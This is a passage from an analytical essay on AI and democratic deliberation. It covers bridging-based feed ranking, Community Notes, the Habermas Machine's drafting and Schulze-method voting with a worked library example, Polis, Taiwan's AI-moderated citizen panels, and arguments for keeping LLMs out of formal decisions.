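Stray and colleagues call their algorithms "prosocial", but somebody has to decide what counts as prosocial. Piccardi's team counted opposition to bipartisanship as one sign of a hostile post, though a person can have good reasons for not wanting her party to compromise. A post needed four signs to be classed as hostile, which protects her to some extent.

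Even when everyone accepts a definition, software can apply it badly. Stray's team dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly picked out long comments. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and sexually explicit language because they flagged too many constructive posts.

This objection applies to every ranked feed. A company that orders posts by clicks and replies has also decided what deserves attention, and few users had a say in that. The objection is weaker against Community Notes than against most systems, because volunteers judge each note and X publishes the algorithm and the ratings. Nudo and colleagues were able to use this public information to show how much Community Notes depends on a few dozen people. A platform that asked an LLM to guess what both parties value would be harder to check, unless it also published the guesses and compared them with what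 people say they value.

Approval from both sides can't be the whole definition either, because the photo of the library's cat would probably meet it easily. Diverse Approval avoided this by requiring its replacement posts to be about political or social issues, but a feed could still fill up with statements that everyone likes because they commit nobody to anything.

### Complaints that only one side supports

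Bridging lets a minority block a note but not publish one. In the invented example, ten right-wing raters kept note A hidden although ninety other people liked it. If those ten had a justified complaint of their own, they would need support from the people who rejected it to publish a note about it.

Suppose Community Notes had existed in 1961, during the Freedom Riders' campaign against segregation. The Supreme Court had already ruled against segregation in restaurants at bus stations that served interstate passengers. A note pointing this out would have been accurate, but many white Southerners would probably have rated it unhelpful. The software would then have attributed much of the note's support to the raters' viewpoints and might never have shown it.

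Complaints shared by people on both sides of the main political divide may do better. Pensioners who can't afford heating vote for different parties, so a post about them might win approval from left and right even if it attracted too few replies to rise in an ordinary feed. But the 2022 version of Community Notes measured viewpoints along only one dimension. If left and right both liked a note that wheelchair users all found insulting, the wheelchair users' objections would barely lower its score, because the software couldn't identify them as a group.

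Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make destructive conflict constructive, not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. This aim is close to Mouffe's hope of turning enemies into adversaries, and it fits the researchers' decision to measure hostility rather than agreement on policy. Still, an algorithm that moves moral outrage down the feed will also move down some justified outrage.

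The risk is smaller when a platform uses bridging only to choose notes, because the original complaint stays in place and people can still argue about it. If the platform ranks the whole feed this way, a complaint that only one side supports may disappear before anyone on the other side could be persuaded.

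## Whether AI can help people deliberate without deciding for them

Public meetings sometimes require people to settle things with their neighbours, which scrolling through a feed doesn't, however well the software orders the posts. But good meetings are slow, only so many people can take part, and confident speakers tend to dominate. Researchers have therefore built AI systems to help people deliberate. The risk is that such a system also does the reasoning that people were supposed to do with each other.

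### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known of these systems, which they built at Google DeepMind. The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Groups usually have five members, who never talk to each other directly.

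1. Each member takes five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts 16 possible "group statements" from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.
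5. The members rank those winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a criticism of it, again in private.
7. The LLM uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The members rank these too, and then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Suppose five residents are discussing the library, and the LLM has drafted only three statements:

- **Keep:** the library should stay open at its present hours.
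- **Share:** the town owes its children and pensioners a warm place to read, but the library could share a building with the youth club.
- **Move:** the library should close, its books should go to the school, and the youth club should get the savings.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Keep | Share | Move |
| Bill | Keep | Share | Move |
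| Carla | Share | Keep | Move |
| Dev | Move | Share | Keep |
| Ewa | Move | Share | Keep |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Carla, Dev and Ewa prefer Share to Keep, and Ann, Bill and Carla prefer Share to Move, so Share wins both comparisons by three votes to two and becomes the group's statement. If only first choices counted, Keep and Move would tie with two votes each and Share would come last. If three statements beat each other in a circle, the method disregards the narrowest victory. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one LLM has written all of them.

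The result depends on the predictions. If the second model wrongly predicted that Carla would rank Keep first, Keep would beat Share and the other statement. The residents' own vote in step 5 can correct such a mistake only if Share is among the statements they see.

### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 with a model far weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can now write such statements, but they are still useful evidence of how people respond to this kind of mediation. 5,734 people in the UK took part. Most came from an online recruitment site, but 200 formed a representative sample of the population.

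In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those written by a human mediator. The researchers picked each mediator at random from the group, trained them, and offered them a bonus for each winning statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Because the mediators were amateurs and the experiment left out the round of criticism and revision, it doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

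The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the share of members on one side of an issue from the share on the other. A group of five split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and one split three to two scores 20. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person changing sides in a group of five typically moves the score by 40 points, so the increase is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

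Agreement didn't increase among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so something about the mediation seems to have mattered, though perhaps not the use of AI. In an exploratory analysis, people converged about as much in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The main advantage of AI may be that it can write a statement in seconds, for as many groups as want one.

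The system took account of minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Even so, members were more likely to move towards the majority's position than away from it.

### Changing one's mind or approving a text

A resident who approves the Share statement may have come to believe that the town owes its pensioners a warm room. She may instead just think that the statement is well written, or that it is the best she will get.

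After each discussion, Tessler and colleagues asked people whether their view had changed. In 30% of cases they said it had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they said it hadn't changed. In 67% of cases they also said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. These figures overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases people reported no change of view and still preferred the group's wording to their own. Some of them had probably agreed with the group from the start and found that the LLM expressed their view better.

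Views changed most clearly in the representative sample, which met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine national issues. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, though they could have missed a modest effect.

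People gave their final answers at the end of a session, so the results don't show whether they held the same views a month later. The answers also had no practical consequences, and it is easier to accept a compromise about prisons in an experiment than a real one about your own library.

Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the others may find it easier to agree, but their agreement will represent less of the town.

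### The defence from common ground

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach using political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma". Democracies aim to count everyone equally, involve as many people as possible, and have participants think the issues through, but existing methods usually sacrifice one of these aims. A referendum counts millions of people equally but doesn't require them to discuss the question. Anyone can join an online forum and argue at length, but organised groups and people with more time have more influence. A deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it in small groups, treats its members equally and makes them think, but few people can take part.

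An AI mediator could ease the trilemma by making careful deliberation practical for large numbers of people. The Habermas Machine's groups had at most five members, so the 2026 paper suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The AI would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would be easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

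This proposal is untested, and it could lose rare but important points. Suppose ten of the thousand residents spend January in the reading room because they can't afford heating. If they sit at ten different tables, each table may leave the point out of its statement, and nobody at the next stage will know that ten people raised it. If they sit together, their table will probably put it first, so whoever assigns the seats would influence the result. According to the paper itself, seeking approval from very large groups might also produce short, bland statements.

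The defence also explains that "common ground", in linguistics, covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A group could find common ground by agreeing on what it disagrees about, or by accepting a result because the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues want the AI's statements to serve as proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject, rather than as binding policy.

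On this account, it isn't a failure if people approve a text without believing all of it. That is a reasonable standard for a conversation, and it may be enough for a shared conception of the common good. A resident who privately doubts that the town owes anyone a warm room can still argue from that premise because the meeting has accepted it. A harder test is whether she still does so when the heating bill doubles. If she doesn't, the agreement was closer to one of Rawls's truces than to an overlapping consensus, and people can't tell the two apart from a one-hour session.

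Habermas himself might not have approved. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted people to structure deliberation around reaching consensus. A system structures deliberation this way when it selects statements for the approval they are likely to win. The round of criticism partly answers the objection, because members can say what the statement gets wrong, but they say it to the machine rather than to each other.

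### Polis and "illusions of consensus"

Anthropic used the voting website Polis to collect public views on its model's values. People vote on comments of up to 140 characters, and the software stores an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses a standard statistical method to map the voters so that people who voted alike are close together, divides the map into groups, and looks for comments that are popular in each group. Polis has no mediator and does not draft a statement.

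A small invented example shows both how this works and what can go wrong:

| Resident | "Keep the library's hours" | "Fund the youth club instead" | "Fix the potholes on Mill Street" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bill | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ewa | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Polis would put Ann and Bill in one group and Dev and Ewa in the other, and report that both groups agree about the potholes. This result is accurate and possibly useful to the council, but it brings the residents no closer to agreeing about the library.

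Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, tells of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis for a reason like this. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, said that Polis had found "consensus" among statements with no substantive connection to one another. He thought people could reach consensus only by discussing things in person. (He also worried about data protection, because Polis is American.)

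Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, builds a broader criticism on this case. She argues that people used to think of consensus as something they achieved by talking, but the makers of Polis treat it as a pattern already present in people's opinions that only needs to be found. She calls the results "illusions of consensus", because a group may think it agrees when the agreement has too little substance to act on. The makers say they ruled out replies because voting takes so little effort that everyone can take part, not just the few who like to write, and because without replies the data form a neat grid that a computer can analyse.

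Her best evidence concerns an experiment with an LLM. In 2018 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve their area. The makers of Polis later gave data from that discussion to Anthropic's Claude and asked for new comments likely to win consensus. One of Claude's suggestions was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' own most popular comments were much more pointed:

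| What residents wanted | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| More say for citizens in development, because developers who profit were "calling the shots" | 143 | 4 |
| Officials with ties to a project to abstain from voting on it | 509 | 23 |
| Better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road | 612 | 29 |

The residents had mostly made demands on their local government, but Claude's comments mostly described what "we" should do and left out the residents' suspicion of developers and officials. If the council had received only Claude's version, it would have learned little more than that people wanted a nice town.

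The comparison is limited because Claude wrote only six comments, working from its general summary of the discussion, and nobody asked the residents to vote on them. The model is also several years old. Still, inoffensive texts often win approval by leaving out the complaint, and a system optimized for approval could easily learn to write that way.

This evidence counts more against the LLM than against Polis. Nearly everyone who voted agreed that officials should abstain when they have a personal stake, which is a specific and political demand. Polis found that agreement by counting votes on what residents had written. It can't show whether anyone formed a view by using it, since people vote without hearing each other's arguments. But it can show people that others already share their view, which should help where residents wrongly believe that their neighbours care only about taxes.

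### Public uses

Bowling Green's county repeated the exercise on a larger scale in early 2025, as part of planning for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and Google's Jigsaw unit used an LLM to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. The results went to the people drawing up the county's plan and did not decide anything by themselves.

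So much agreement is encouraging in a divided country, but people voted on each idea separately. A resident could support a new library, a new youth club and lower taxes without choosing between them. People form much of their idea of the common good when they have to decide which good things they owe each other first, and the residents had not yet done that.

Taiwan has gone further in linking deliberation to a decision. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought about 450 randomly chosen citizens together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements in small groups run by an AI moderator. The citizens made recommendations, but the decision stayed with elected legislators, who that July passed a law that, among other things, required large platforms to verify who their advertisers are.

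The moderator came from Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections that researchers ran on the same platform in six middle-income countries. Groups of eight to ten people talked by video during a programme of about ten hours over two days. The software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't spoken, stepped in when someone was uncivil and kept the group to its agenda. Near the end of each discussion, it prompted the group to write two questions for a panel of experts.

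This design is better than the others at showing whether people come to hold a view. Participants and a control group that didn't deliberate both answer a survey afterwards, so the researchers can compare their views. The software doesn't write a statement for participants to approve. Participants also hear one another speak, unlike members of a Habermas Machine group. However, the process takes each participant about ten hours.

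### Keeping formal decisions away from AI

In a paper since retitled *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali argue for keeping LLMs out of formal decisions, mainly because of losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept the result. A majority vote helps to secure this consent because anyone can understand the procedure and check the count. An LLM doesn't, because nobody can inspect how it reached its answer, it might answer differently if asked again, and somebody may have tampered with it.

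Part of the Habermas Machine passes this test, because anyone can recount the five rankings in the library example and confirm that Share won. But nobody can check in the same way why the LLM drafted those three statements and not others, or why the second model predicted that Carla would put Share first. The members' own vote partly makes up for this. An outvoted resident could therefore reasonably accept the statement as a starting point for discussion but reject it as the town's decision.

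Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies need AI to write new proposals, because politics rarely lacks them. They suspect that some AI statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide a disagreement. Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence against this, at least for small groups. It is harder to answer their point that conditions in the experiments were unusually favourable, because people were calmly discussing questions in which they had little at stake. The 2026 defence concedes that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered politically, or whether some would misstate their opinions to influence the statement.

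An elected assembly could also take advice from AI and still make the decision itself. Špecián suggests having several LLM advisers debate each other and write dissenting opinions, so that members hear more than one side before they vote. This would provide a check on factual claims, which the Habermas Machine lacks. It doesn't check facts and will base a statement on false opinions if people give it those.

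### Where support ends

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, try to define where AI stops supporting deliberation and starts replacing it. They want AI to preserve people's freedom to make up their own minds, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and add to active citizenship instead of replacing it. In their view, AI may summarise, translate, moderate and ask questions, but people should do the reasoning and reach the conclusions. As safeguards, they propose that AI offer several options instead of one recommendation, that people be required to check what it writes, and that its use be optional.

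They also distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have said from AI that generates a statement of agreement. They say the second kind risks replacing human deliberation. By this test, Polis is acceptable and the Habermas Machine is doubtful, although they also cite it as a useful way to find areas of agreement.

The distinction between AI that writes statements and AI that leaves the writing to participants is helpful, but it doesn't quite separate helping people deliberate from deciding for them. Human mediators write statements too, and the groups they help are still deliberating. Polis participants write every statement themselves, yet they can avoid answering anyone. It seems more important that people have to deal with each other's reasons and can reject what the system produces. The Habermas Machine does well at letting members reject its statements, but it only partly makes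 them deal with each other's reasons, because an LLM blends those reasons before members read them.

In an earlier experiment, AI helped people discuss a policy without deciding for them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to reword messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The conversations were about gun control, and people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, according to Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. A town that will go on disagreeing about its library may benefit more from this willingness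 to hear opponents than from a statement everyone approves.

At the other extreme, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. It argues that human attention is now the limit, because AI has made mediation quick but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This is true, but the proposal treats the time people spend on each other's arguments as a burden to remove. Lazar and Manuali object that people can't develop civic virtue by handing politics to an AI agent, and that they lose the chance to have their minds changed by someone who disagrees. If a resident's agent and her neighbour's agent agreed overnight to put the library and the youth club in one building, that might well be the right answer. But neither resident would have had to listen to the other, and if the building turned out to be too small, they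 would have to start from the beginning.
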